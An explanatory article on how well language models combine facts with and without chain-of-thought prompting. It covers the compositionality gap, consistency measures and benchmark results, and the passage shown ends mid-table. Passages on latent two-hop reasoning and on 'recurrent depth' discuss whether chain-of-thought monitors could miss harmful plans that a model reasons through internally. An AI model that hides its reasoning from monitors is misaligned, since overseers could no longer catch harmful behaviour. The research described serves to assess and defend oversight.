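# Chain-of-thought prompting and factual composition: when step-by-step instructions help and when they lower consistency

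## What does it mean for a model to combine facts and to answer consistently?

A large language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Many questions people ask these models require combining several facts. Ranking four inventions by date, for instance, requires knowing four dates and comparing them. Chain-of-thought prompting means telling a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers, or showing it examples that do so, and it often helps models answer more of these questions correctly. In some experiments, though, the same instruction made answers about the individual facts vary more from one asking to the next. Understanding these experiments requires some definitions, because researchers use "combining facts" and "consistency" for several different measurements, and a model can do well on one and badly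 on another.

### The mother of the singer of "Superstition"

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) gave models unfinished sentences such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The correct completion, Lula, depends on two atomic facts, which are facts one can ask for in a single question: Stevie Wonder sang "Superstition", and his mother was Lula. Each fact is a hop, so this is a two-hop question. Stevie Wonder is the bridge entity, the intermediate answer that links the hops but does not appear in the question. Written as functions, the facts are singer("Superstition") = Stevie Wonder and mother(Stevie Wonder) = Lula. The composed question is mother(singer("Superstition")), where the output of the inner function must become the input of the outer one.

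Some compositions have no bridge. *Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) opens with an example, the question of which came first, the telephone or flight. A model can recall the two dates in either order, but it then has to compare them. Depth is the number of atomic facts a question requires, so this question and the one about Lula both have a depth of two.

All of this assumes that the model can draw only on its training. *Understanding and Improving Zero-shot Multi-hop Reasoning in Generative Question Answering* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this closed-book setting from an open-book one. A closed-book model computes P(a | q; θ), the probability of an answer a given the question q and the model's parameters θ, the numbers set by training. An open-book model computes P(a | c, q; θ), where c is text retrieved by a search. If the prompt already contains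 the sentences "The singer of 'Superstition' is Stevie Wonder" and "The mother of Stevie Wonder is Lula", the model only has to join them. A closed-book model also has to recall them, so a wrong answer could come from an error in recalling the facts or in joining them.

A model can produce its closed-book answer in several ways. In direct answering, it outputs "Lula" without writing any reasoning first, so any combining of the two facts has to happen inside the network. Researchers call this latent reasoning. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user adds an instruction such as "think step by step", and the model writes that Stevie Wonder sang the song, that his mother was Lula, and that the answer is therefore Lula. The bridge entity, Stevie Wonder, is now part of the text, and every later token depends on it.

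In thinking mode, a model writes a similar but usually much longer text without being prompted to, because its developer has trained it to reason before it answers. Users can switch this mode on and off in some model families. For example, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran six models from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family both ways in *Same Question, Different Answers*.

Recent models can reason before they reply even when the prompt doesn't ask for steps. In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared a "Direct" prompt with prompts that split the question into steps. One of their nine models was OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with its reasoning effort set to medium, a setting in which the model reasons before replying even to the Direct prompt. Its score on that prompt is therefore evidence about the prompt, but much weaker evidence about what the model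 can do without reasoning.

### The compositionality gap

Press and colleagues coined the term "compositionality gap" in 2022 for a failure that is easy to reproduce: a model answers both single-hop questions correctly and then gets the combined question wrong. As a fraction,

gap = (questions with both hops right but the composed answer wrong) ÷ (questions with both hops right).

A model that has never learned who sang "Superstition" will fail the two-hop question too, but that failure isn't counted, because the denominator includes only questions for which the model knows both facts.

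The original measurement tested OpenAI's GPT-3 models on two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic knowledge. According to *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025), the models consistently failed on compositions whose hops they could solve separately.

The gap has narrowed since GPT-3 but has not closed. Khandelwal and Pavlick measured a gap of 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model they tested, with 1 billion parameters, and 39% for the largest, with 405 billion. GPT-4o had a gap of 49%, while o4-mini, a reasoning model of the same generation, had 18%. These percentages are not directly comparable with the GPT-3 results because the newer test mixed factual chains with arithmetic and translation, and it prompted the models with bare input-output pairs, whereas Press and colleagues used full questions.

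*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) examined this failure in a much smaller test, with 20 two-hop chains and three small models. Qwen3-1.7B correctly answered all 20 first hops and all 20 second hops, but only 12 of the composed questions in their main wording, a gap of 40%. The typical mistake was to give the bridge entity instead of the final answer, such as "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country.

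The gap is a useful measure, but it has two known flaws. The first is that a model can get a composed question right without composing anything. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, the closed-book model UnifiedQA showed the expected gap, missing 15% of the composed questions whose two parts it had answered correctly. But when it had answered only the second hop correctly, it still got 46% of the composed questions right, and it could hardly have done so by following the chain.

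Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give an example of how a model can reach the right answer without combining facts. Asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model may answer "United States" without identifying the year as 1984, because her name and that country appear together so often in its training text. They also found that the question set of Press and colleagues allows such shortcuts, which make a model look better at combining facts than it is.

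The gap can also err in the opposite direction, by counting unreliable recall as a failure to combine facts. This happens when a model answers a single-hop question correctly once but fails it when the wording changes slightly. Yu and colleagues raise this objection and propose first checking that the model still gets each fact right when the question is reworded (atomic stability), then counting only the composition errors that remain (residual composition failure).

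### Consistent with what?

That objection relies on a notion of consistency, but the survey *Consistency in Language Models* (2025) found many narrow definitions in use, some of which contradict each other. Three are easy to confuse because each involves asking for the same fact twice and comparing the answers.

Paraphrase consistency means that a model gives the same answer to differently worded versions of one question, such as "Who is the mother of the singer of 'Superstition'?" and "'Superstition' is a song; what is its singer's mother called?" Faghih and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini write the rewordings, then filtered out any that were too close to the original or changed its meaning. They used deterministic decoding so that random variation in the output would not be mistaken for an effect of the phrasing. On factual questions, they label each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted,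 and count a set of paraphrases as inconsistent only if the labels differ, so a model that gives two different wrong names still counts as consistent.

An accuracy score can hide this kind of instability. In the test with 20 chains, Gemma-3-1B answered 11 composed questions correctly in each of two wordings, but only nine of those questions were the same. Two chains went from correct to incorrect with the change in wording, and two went from incorrect to correct.

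Run-to-run agreement measures whether a model gives the same answer when the identical prompt is run again. Models normally draw each token at random, in proportion to its estimated probability, so some variation is expected. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which should remove that variation but doesn't entirely. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that commercial interfaces give varying output even at this setting. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the response can change with the number and version of the graphics processors and with the number of requests processed together. Tiny rounding differences in early tokens lead to different chains of thought, and reasoning models are affected most. When two greedy runs disagree, an experimenter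 therefore can't assume that the prompt was the cause.

Cross-method agreement compares a model's direct answer with the one it reaches in steps. In the most thorough version that Madhwal and colleagues tried, they first ask the model "Who sang 'Superstition'?" and then, in a separate call, ask about the mother of whomever it named. They never show it the original question. They checked by hand how every question was split into steps, so a faulty split can't cause a disagreement. They recorded a disagreement whenever the two final answers differed in meaning, whether or not either was correct.

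*Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs* (Chen, Phang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a closely related property, compositional consistency. A model is compositionally consistent on a question if its final answer stays the same when a sub-step is replaced with the model's own answer to that sub-step. To test this with (2 × 3) + (6 / 2), one first asks for 2 × 3. If the model outputs 6, one then asks for 6 + (6 / 2) and compares the result with the model's answer to the full expression. For the running example, one asks who sang "Superstition", replaces "the singer of 'Superstition'" with the model's answer, and checks whether the mother's name stays the same.

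The strict definition also requires the answer to the sub-step to be correct. Suppose a model names Michael Jackson as the singer of "Superstition" and answers "Katherine", his mother's name, to both the original question and the rewritten one. Chen and colleagues' definition classes this case as inconsistent, although in everyday terms the model is coherent and has one fact wrong. If the sub-answer is wrong and the two final answers differ, the case counts as neither consistent nor inconsistent. The final answer doesn't have to be correct, so a model that correctly names Stevie Wonder but gives the same wrong name for his mother both times counts as consistent.

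Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3 models and GPT-4 between August 2022 and June 2023. Even the best of them were compositionally consistent less than 50% of the time on arithmetic and less than 65% of the time on translating questions about US geography into a formal query language. In arithmetic, 90% of the inconsistencies arose after the model had evaluated the sub-expression correctly. Neither task involves recalling facts, so only the definition, not the percentages, carries over to questions like the one about Lula.

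### Why accuracy can rise while agreement falls

One might expect that a method which gives more right answers also gives steadier ones. A little arithmetic shows why it need not. Suppose that on a certain question a model gives its possible answers with probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on. If two runs are independent, the chance that both produce the first answer is p₁ × p₁, the chance that both produce the second is p₂ × p₂, and so on down the list. The chance that they agree on anything at all is the sum:

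agreement = p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

The formula does not depend on which answer is correct. In an invented example, a model that answers directly gives one particular wrong name 90% of the time and the right name 10% of the time. When it answers step by step, it gives the right name 60% of the time and each of two wrong names 20% of the time.

| | Accuracy | Two runs agree | Two runs agree and are right |
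|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 10% | 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% | 1% |
| Step by step | 60% | 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 44% | 36% |

The written steps made the model six times as accurate but cut its agreement nearly in half. The last column shows that the steps helped, and for most purposes that is the measure a user cares about. Agreement alone would make the steps look harmful.

By the same formula, a model with accuracy a on a question can reach an agreement of at most a² + (1 − a)², and only if all its errors are the same. At 60% accuracy, the maximum is 52%. To match the 82% agreement of the consistently wrong direct answer, step-by-step answering would need an accuracy of at least 90%. So as a model moves from reliably wrong to reliably right on a question, its runs will disagree more often in between, and a method that improves accuracy only partway will leave its answers inconsistent.

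Measurements of real models show a similar divergence. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Faghih and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 answered 38.3% of the original questions correctly and gave conflicting results in 29.7% of the paraphrase sets. Llama-3.1 8B was right only 0.9% of the time but conflicted in just 4.2% of the sets, because it rarely answered at all. On a subset of the questions, it declined 95.3% of the time. Qwen-3 1.7B was about as inaccurate, with 1.1% correct, yet it conflicted in 47.2% of the sets. With so few correct answers, most of its conflicts must have been between a wrong answer and no answer.

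A model can also be consistently wrong without declining anything. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures outcome consistency in agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many actions. Under its measure, an agent that fails the same task every time is fully consistent. For factual questions, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call this a self-consistent error. They took each wrong answer that a model gave under greedy decoding, sampled 15 more answers to the same question, and applied the label if all 16 meant the same thing. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, errors that varied between samples were much rarer in larger models, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more so.

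Agreement between samples is still some evidence that an answer is right. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, measure how well it separates right answers from wrong ones and report values between 0.61 and 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But agreement can't reveal self-consistent errors, because the samples agree on the wrong answer. When Tan and colleagues tried to detect these errors from how much repeated samples vary, the detector did about as well as guessing, and sometimes worse. A second model was more useful. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

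## How well do models combine facts without writing out the steps?

How much a step-by-step instruction can help depends on how well the model does without one. That baseline is hard to measure with real facts, because a model may have memorised the whole answer or taken a shortcut, as in the Olympics question about Scarlett Johansson. Testing models on invented facts avoids both problems.

### Russ, Hay and a city called Showing

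In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) made up 693 chains of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in Showing". They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on these facts. Since Russ appears nowhere else, a model that can name the city where Russ's spouse was born must have combined the two facts.

For 450 of the chains, the training texts also included the two-hop question, answered once with steps and once directly, to give the models examples of the skill. For the other 243, the texts included only the single facts, in separate documents and in 30 wordings each. The test consisted of the two-hop questions about those 243 chains.

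All four models recalled the single facts and answered the two-hop questions well when told to go step by step. When they had to answer directly, they did no better than chance. For the two open models, the researchers could also check the probability assigned to the correct city. It was about the same as for a city taken at random from the other test answers.

Llama 3 8B did answer some of the questions without writing out the steps when both facts of a chain had appeared in the same training document. It also did so with no fine-tuning when the prompt contained both facts, mixed in with those of ten other chains. The same-document result is weaker evidence of composition than it looks because, as Balesni and colleagues point out, reading both facts together teaches the model to associate Russ with Showing directly, so it may answer without using Hay.

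Their best evidence for real composition comes from questions that link an invented fact to a real one. They taught Llama 3 8B that, for example, the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked about properties of Scala that the model knew from its original training, such as its release year. Across 17 sets of such facts, the model recalled more than 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the real ones, and answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions without writing out the steps. No shortcut could have produced this result, but the model combined the facts in only about three in ten cases where it knew both.

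The researchers are interested in this question because of AI safety. If a model can't join two facts without writing out the steps, any complicated harmful plan would presumably have to appear in its written reasoning, where people or other programs could catch it. The results on fully invented chains would support that hope if considered alone, but the results on the Scala questions undermine it. Balesni and colleagues also doubt that trivia is a good stand-in for planning, because the facts a misbehaving agent needs may already be in its prompt. They recommend testing directly whether a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning catches harmful behaviour.

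### Countries and years

A model may not use facts learned in a short round of fine-tuning the same way it uses facts from its main training. Yang and colleagues therefore kept to real facts in their test set, SOCRATES, and tried to remove the shortcuts.

They took chains of facts from Wikidata, a public database, and discarded every chain whose starting name and final answer appeared together in any of about 4.8 billion documents. These documents stood in for the tested models' training data, most of which is secret. To rule out guesses, they excluded a question for any model that still answered it correctly when the prompt said only "the person" in place of the name. They also excluded answers in which the model wrote down the bridge entity first. In the celebrity set of Press and colleagues, 85% of the questions failed the co-occurrence check.

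SOCRATES scores a model only on composed questions whose two facts it knows, so the share it gets wrong is its compositionality gap. Without written steps, the best of the 41 models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 8.4%, and GPT-4o, which scored 7.6%. GPT-4o's gap was therefore about 92%, far wider than the 49% from Khandelwal and Pavlick's mixed, unfiltered test. With written steps, GPT-4o scored 92.8%.

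Accuracy without written steps varied widely with the type of bridge entity. When the bridge was a country (as in "the national anthem of the country where this person was born"), GPT-4o answered 84.5% of questions correctly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 82.6%. When it was a year, they answered 5.7% and 6.7% correctly. The type of bridge mattered much less when the models wrote out the steps. The overall score is in effect the score for year questions, which make up 6,975 of the 7,232. Only 166 questions have a country as the bridge, and the checks for guessing and missing knowledge remove some of those, so the success rate above 80% is based on a small number of questions.

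Yang and colleagues suspect that models do well on countries because training texts often mention facts about a country together or already combined. If so, part of this success may resemble the same-document result above. But models do sometimes combine facts without such help. OLMo 7B's complete training data is public, so the researchers could confirm that the starting name and the answer never appeared in the same training sequence. Of the 110 chains whose single facts the model learned at some point in training, it answered the composed question correctly at some point for 13. In 12 of those 13, it had learned the single facts first.

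### What newer models can do

All of those models date from 2024 or earlier, and more recent ones do much better. One set of questions includes items such as "Which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died?" The model must answer immediately, and always picking the most likely answer would score below 5%. GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-hop questions right. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025. "Filler" means that the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the question. These numbers contain no information about the answer, but they give the model more tokens to compute over before it replies.

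| | Two hops | Two hops with filler | Three hops | Three hops with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

On four hops, every model was at or near chance. Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than the older Opus 4. Missing knowledge doesn't explain this, since Opus 4.5 correctly answered 99.7% of the single-hop questions, and 96.8% of the composed ones when allowed to reason. The Gemini figures are a little less certain than the Claude ones because Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off. The test used a prompt that usually suppressed reasoning and counted any answer with visible reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that some reasoning went unseen.

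A variant of this test asked models to add two recalled numbers, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death. Opus 4.5 was right 85.7% of the time when the prompt repeated the question five times, and Gemini 3 Pro was right 89.0% of the time with filler. When the models also had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum, their scores fell to 7.3% and 36.0%. A model can recall the two numbers in parallel, but it can't look up the element until it has the sum. Deciding whether the telephone or flight came first is closer to the addition, because neither date depends on the other. The low scores on chained questions therefore probably exaggerate how badly models compare dates without written steps.

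In October 2026, *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues) tested longer chains of facts on 15 open models, which anyone can download, with reasoning switched off. The questions linked one to six Wikidata facts, or hops, and the paper tested each model only on chains whose facts it could all recall when asked separately. From memory, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron correctly answered 37–64% of the two-hop questions but at most 12% of the four-hop questions.

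That fall is steeper than it would be if each extra join were equally likely to fail. A model that makes one join 64% of the time should make three in a row about 26% of the time (0.64 × 0.64 × 0.64). Gemini 3 Pro's results with filler fit this pattern up to three hops, where the expected score is 36% (0.60 × 0.60) and the model scored 34%. At four hops the expected score is about 22%, but the model was close to chance. Something besides accumulated independent errors seems to limit the longer chains.

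Models did much better when the prompt contained the facts. Detkov and colleagues gave every entity an invented name, so that the models couldn't rely on memory, and added 16 decoy chains. The same three models then answered every two-hop question correctly and at least 94% of the three-hop ones. Kimi scored 81% at four hops and 29% at six, where the other two had fallen to chance. When the prompt used the real names, so that the models could draw on both memory and the prompt, accuracy at six hops was 36–71%.

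Models need a great deal of training before they can combine facts without writing out the steps, even when the facts are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test of seven short sentences: three people's birth years, three statements that someone was born in the same year as one of them, and a question. Guessing would score 33.3%. After training on a trillion tokens of general text, models of the standard design with 8 billion parameters scored about 50%, but adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of their advantage over guessing. All the other models did no better than guessing.

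Models can also fail on facts given in the prompt when the task involves more than following a chain. Detkov and colleagues listed the connections in a random network of 50–60 points and asked models for a point exactly two steps from a given one. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron succeeded only 9–40% of the time, although they almost always named a direct neighbour correctly. The two-step task requires a model to consider several branches and rule out points that are also direct neighbours, so a wrong answer is not purely a failure to combine two facts.

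The strongest closed models have since done much better. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had to start from a city whose airport is named after an inventor and name the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname. Both had to answer immediately, and the interface showed no reasoning tokens. Successive versions of the question made the city harder to identify.

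| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with "the longest river flowing through Ulm" for the Danube | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with "the birth city of Albert Einstein" for Ulm | 20% | 0% |

These questions come from a set of 24 hand-written prompts, each run 20 to 50 times, so the percentages are rough. But Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24, and a larger test had a similar result. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tests 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, without letting them write any reasoning before they answer. On the test suite's "n-hop lookup" task, GPT-5.5 scored 63%, while Astra answered all 1,000 questions correctly, including chains of ten hops. If the prompt supplies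 the links, as the task's name suggests, this task is closer to the easier half of *ImplicitHop* than to recall from memory.

### Where the chain breaks inside the network

A language model passes each token through a fixed sequence of layers. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that a model can do only a limited amount of computation in one pass, and can do more by writing down an intermediate result and reading it back in. To answer a two-hop question directly, the model has to look up both facts within those layers.

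One explanation for the failures is that the second lookup comes too late. Suppose layer 20 holds the fact that Stevie Wonder sang "Superstition", and layer 10 holds his mother's name. By the time the model has identified Stevie Wonder, it has already passed the layer that holds her name.

Balesni and colleagues doubted that this was the whole explanation. If facts were spread over the layers at random, about half of the pairs would be in a usable order, and models should score about 50% rather than zero. The researchers also put the facts in the right order in Llama 3 8B by training the first facts only into lower layers and the second facts only into higher ones, but the model still couldn't answer the two-hop questions directly.

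The researchers proposed instead that the model produces the bridge entity in a form that the second lookup can't use. Learning "Russ's spouse is Hay" trains a model to produce Hay as an output, while learning "Hay was born in Showing" trains it to respond to Hay as an input. To answer a two-hop question directly, the model must use the output of the first lookup as the input to the second, but it may represent the two differently. The researchers tried adding a training signal that rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity partway through the question, but this failed too.

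Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, found evidence that both timing and form matter. In the experiments, Shi fine-tuned a model on a new fact, for example that a woman is now a citizen of Japan. The model answered correctly when asked for her country, but when asked for her country's head of state, it tended to name the head of state of her old country or just answer "Japan".

To locate the problem, Shi took an unedited model and replaced its internal state at the words "the country of citizenship of" this person with the state the same model has when it reads the country's name in a plain sentence. Replacing the state in early-to-middle layers recovered 60–90% of the accuracy the model reached when the question named the country. The same change in late layers had no such effect, as the too-late explanation predicts.

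The form of the fact turned out to matter as well. After ordinary fine-tuning, the internal state at that phrase was no closer to the model's state for Japan than it had been before. Shi added a penalty to the training to correct this:

penalty = ‖h − e‖² ÷ ‖e‖²

Here h is the model's internal state in a chosen layer at the end of the phrase, and e is the original model's state in that layer when it processes "This is about Japan". The penalty is zero when h and e are identical. Another penalty keeps facts about other people unchanged.

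Shi tried the method on the half-invented chains of Balesni and colleagues. Llama 3 8B answered 17% of the two-hop questions after ordinary fine-tuning and 49% with the correction. Its score was unlikely to exceed 67%, which it reached when the question named the real entity directly. With the earlier training signals, which targeted the output or input form of the bridge's name, it answered at most 22%. This is good evidence for the wrong-form account, at least for newly taught facts. But the bridge was always an entity the model already knew, so the experiments don't explain the results on fully invented chains.

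The same flaw seems to affect facts from a model's original training. For questions where Qwen2.5-7B already knew both facts, Shi retrained the model on the first fact with the correction. This added no new information, but accuracy on the composed questions rose from 75% to 89%. After ordinary fine-tuning on the same text, accuracy was 57%.

Models may fail to combine facts without writing out the steps because ordinary training doesn't always teach their upper layers to look facts up. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained a small eight-layer network from scratch on artificial facts and some of their two-hop combinations. The network could answer new combinations if the second fact had already been used as a second hop in training. It failed every time if that fact had appeared only on its own. When the network learns a fact on its own, the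 lower layers find the answer and the upper layers pass it to the output, so the upper layers never learn to look the fact up.

When Zhang and colleagues instead ran the internal state through the same layers twice, the network succeeded on every type of combination. The second pass could use the lookups learned in the first.

GPT-6 Astra may owe some of its ability to a similar design. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, covers reports that the model reuses its layers in this way. "Depth" here refers to layers, not the number of facts in a question. Some safety researchers worry that such models do more of their reasoning where nobody can read it, while OpenAI's chief scientist says the company is committed to keeping its models' written reasoning interpretable. Architecture is unlikely to be the only cause. In OpenAI's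 *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), models reasoned better without written steps after some architectural changes, and also when their basic training had made them better at predicting text.

All of these accounts assume that the model finds the bridge before the answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, tested that assumption by reading out which entities a model's internal states encode at each layer. Their results for two-hop questions did not contradict it, but for longer chains, the final answer often became readable at an earlier layer than the bridge. In four-hop questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the answer first became readable at layer 4.2 on average, at the last word of the question, while the first bridge entity became readable at layer 5.6, at the name that starts the chain.

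Liu and colleagues conclude that a model recalls many related facts at once in its early layers and selects among them later. Their result doesn't show that the model composed the facts in some other order, because an answer that appears before its bridge could also come from the kind of association that SOCRATES filters out. But the result does make it unlikely that models handle longer chains by looking up one fact after another in strict order.

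A smaller experiment may help explain why models sometimes answer with the bridge itself. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, three small models correctly answered questions such as "Who is the uncle of the main character of The Lion King?" Copying in the activity of 12 neurons from the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" made the models begin their answer with the bridge ("Simba" instead of "Scar") in 26 of 32 cases. Copying the activity of 12 random neurons never changed the preferred answer. But copying activity from an unrelated chain into the original 12 neurons also weakened the correct answer, so these neurons don't carry only the bridge.

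Writing out the steps avoids both obstacles. Once a model has written "Stevie Wonder", the name enters the network again at the first layer, as an ordinary word. The model can then use every layer for the second lookup, and the name is in the form in which the model learned facts about him. This works only if the written name is correct.

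## How much do step-by-step instructions add, and for which models?

Writing down the bridge entity should make a chained question easier, and three studies from early 2026 measured how much easier. GPT-5.1, a model from November 2025, gained 32 percentage points in one study and almost nothing in another. The results seem to conflict mostly because the studies differ in who worked out the steps, the researchers or the model, and in what the models actually did under the "direct" prompt.

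### Four hops to Fine Gael

Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Omanic*, tested the plain instruction on 25 models. Their test has 967 closed-book questions with four hops each, and every question includes at least one mathematical hop. In one of them, the model has to name a political party in the home country of the author of *Candida*. The party must date from as many years before 1968 as there are ways to choose a committee of three from seven people. The solution runs as follows:

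1. Bernard Shaw wrote *Candida*.
2. Shaw was a citizen of Ireland.
3. Seven people can form 7 × 6 × 5 ÷ (3 × 2 × 1) = 35 different committees of three.
4. 1968 − 35 = 1933, the year in which Fine Gael came into being.

The model chooses among four Irish parties, so guessing would score 25%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped write the questions, and ten students then spent about 300 hours checking and correcting the sub-questions and their answers.

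The direct prompt asked only for the letter of the right option. The other prompt told the model to think step by step and end with the letter. Neither prompt hinted at what the steps were. The table shows the percentage of correct choices for ten of the models.

| | Direct | Step by step | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 39.40 | 71.68 | +32.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 44.88 | 72.60 | +27.7 |
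| GPT-5.4 | 49.22 | 70.84 | +21.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.04 | 59.57 | +19.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.43 | 73.11 | +17.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.23 | 42.50 | +17.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61.97 | 76.68 | +14.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.22 | 75.90 | +8.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 75.92 | 72.67 | −3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.77 | 54.60 | −8.2 |

Nineteen of the 25 models, including small open models and some of the strongest of early 2026, gained between 15 and 32 points. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the true effect is probably larger than the measured 17.7 points, because it must often have written out some reasoning even without step-by-step instructions. Its replies to the direct prompts averaged 611 tokens, against 13 for GPT-5.4.

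A model that has learned to reason by default has little to gain from an instruction to go step by step. The DeepSeek model near the bottom of the table is Llama 3.3 70B after further training on reasoning texts written by DeepSeek's R1. It scored 75.92% without the instruction, while the ordinary Llama 3.3 scored 59.57% with it.

Gemini 2.5 Flash's results are harder to explain. Its replies averaged 3,837 tokens when it answered step by step, and its accuracy also fell on the single sub-questions, from 91.5% to 81.4% on the first one. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite averaged 6,453 tokens, more than any other model, and its accuracy on the last sub-question dropped from 45.5% to 26.8%, about chance level. Replies cut off before giving an answer letter would produce a pattern like this, but Gu and colleagues don't discuss this possibility.

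### Steps don't supply missing facts

Gu and colleagues also asked the models each of the four sub-questions separately, then grouped the composed questions by how many sub-questions a model got wrong. When a model got all four right, it still answered only about 60% of the composed questions correctly under the direct prompt, and the step-by-step instruction added 21.9 points. The gain shrank with each additional sub-question the model got wrong. With three wrong, the instruction made almost no difference (−0.7 points).

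The figures for the group with no errors amount to an average compositionality gap across models of about 40% without written steps and about 18% with them. Both averages are probably too low, because a lucky guess among four options counts as a success.

Not all of the overall gain has to come from better joining, though. Written steps also made the models better at the parts. GPT-5.4's accuracy on the four sub-questions was 85.6%, 87.0%, 84.8% and 66.1% under the direct prompt, and 93.8%, 95.7%, 92.7% and 79.6% step by step. If a composed answer were right exactly when all four parts were right, and errors on the parts were independent, GPT-5.4 should score

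direct: 0.856 × 0.870 × 0.848 × 0.661 ≈ 42%

step by step: 0.938 × 0.957 × 0.927 × 0.796 ≈ 66%

That is a gain of 24 points, close to the actual 21.6. The calculation is crude, and it can't explain the 21.9-point gain on questions where a model had all four parts right. But "right" there means that the model picked the correct option once, and some of those picks will have been guesses or shaky recall. Yu and colleagues raise the same objection to the compositionality gap in general. The *Omanic* scores show that the instruction helps a great deal with questions that combine facts, but they don't clearly show how much of that help is with the combining itself.

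The last hop was the weak point for every model in the main comparison, with or without written steps. Gu and colleagues tested how much of this came from errors carried over from earlier hops. Under direct prompting, the error rate on the last hop was 28.3% when the model received the correct answers to all earlier sub-questions and 33.0% when it had to build on its own answers. Carried-over errors therefore account for fewer than five of the 33 points, and the rest comes from the difficulty of the last hop itself. That hop may be hard because it can combine several steps. In the Fine Gael question, the fourth "single" hop asks which Irish party dates from 35 years before 1968, which requires a subtraction and then a search through the founding dates of several parties.

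### Claude's two scores

Gu and colleagues also asked the questions without the four options and counted an answer as an exact match only if it agreed with the reference word for word. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked step by step, its exact-match score fell from 20.73% to 14.81%, although its multiple-choice score rose from 55.43% to 73.11%.

The researchers read the replies and found that Claude's score fell because of formatting. The prompt asked for the final answer on its own line, but Claude often left it in the middle of its prose, where the scoring program couldn't detect it. Claude's replies averaged 1,812 tokens, four times as many as GPT-5.4's. The lower score is therefore not evidence that Claude reasoned worse with written steps.

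Exact-match scores can also overstate the benefit of step-by-step instructions. DeepSeek's retrained Llama got 1.72% exact matches under the direct prompt and 41.27% step by step, while its multiple-choice score fell by three points. Recalling an answer is harder than choosing one, but not by enough to explain the gap between 76% on multiple choice and 2% on exact match. Much of the gain must come from the instruction to put the answer on its own line. The multiple-choice scores are therefore a better guide to what written steps add.

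### Giving the model the right steps

In *Omanic*, the model has to find the steps itself. Madhwal and colleagues instead supplied the steps, as a hand-checked list of sub-questions for each of 1,433 questions from six public test sets. For "Which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital city?", the sub-questions are which countries were the founding members, what their capitals are, and which of those capitals is northernmost.

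The model answered either the full list of sub-questions in one call or each sub-question in a separate call. The table gives accuracy in percent for three of the six test sets. Each cell shows the results for direct answering, the full list in one call, and separate calls, in that order.

| | Bamboogle | HotpotQA | FRAMES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.3 / 39.8 / 48.0 | 25.3 / 26.3 / 27.5 | 8.9 / 17.4 / 18.8 |
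| Qwen2.5 72B | 31.7 / 58.5 / 61.0 | 34.9 / 36.1 / 36.1 | 17.4 / 29.4 / 29.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.5 / 72.4 / 68.3 | 41.3 / 46.0 / 42.8 | 26.6 / 39.2 / 40.6 |
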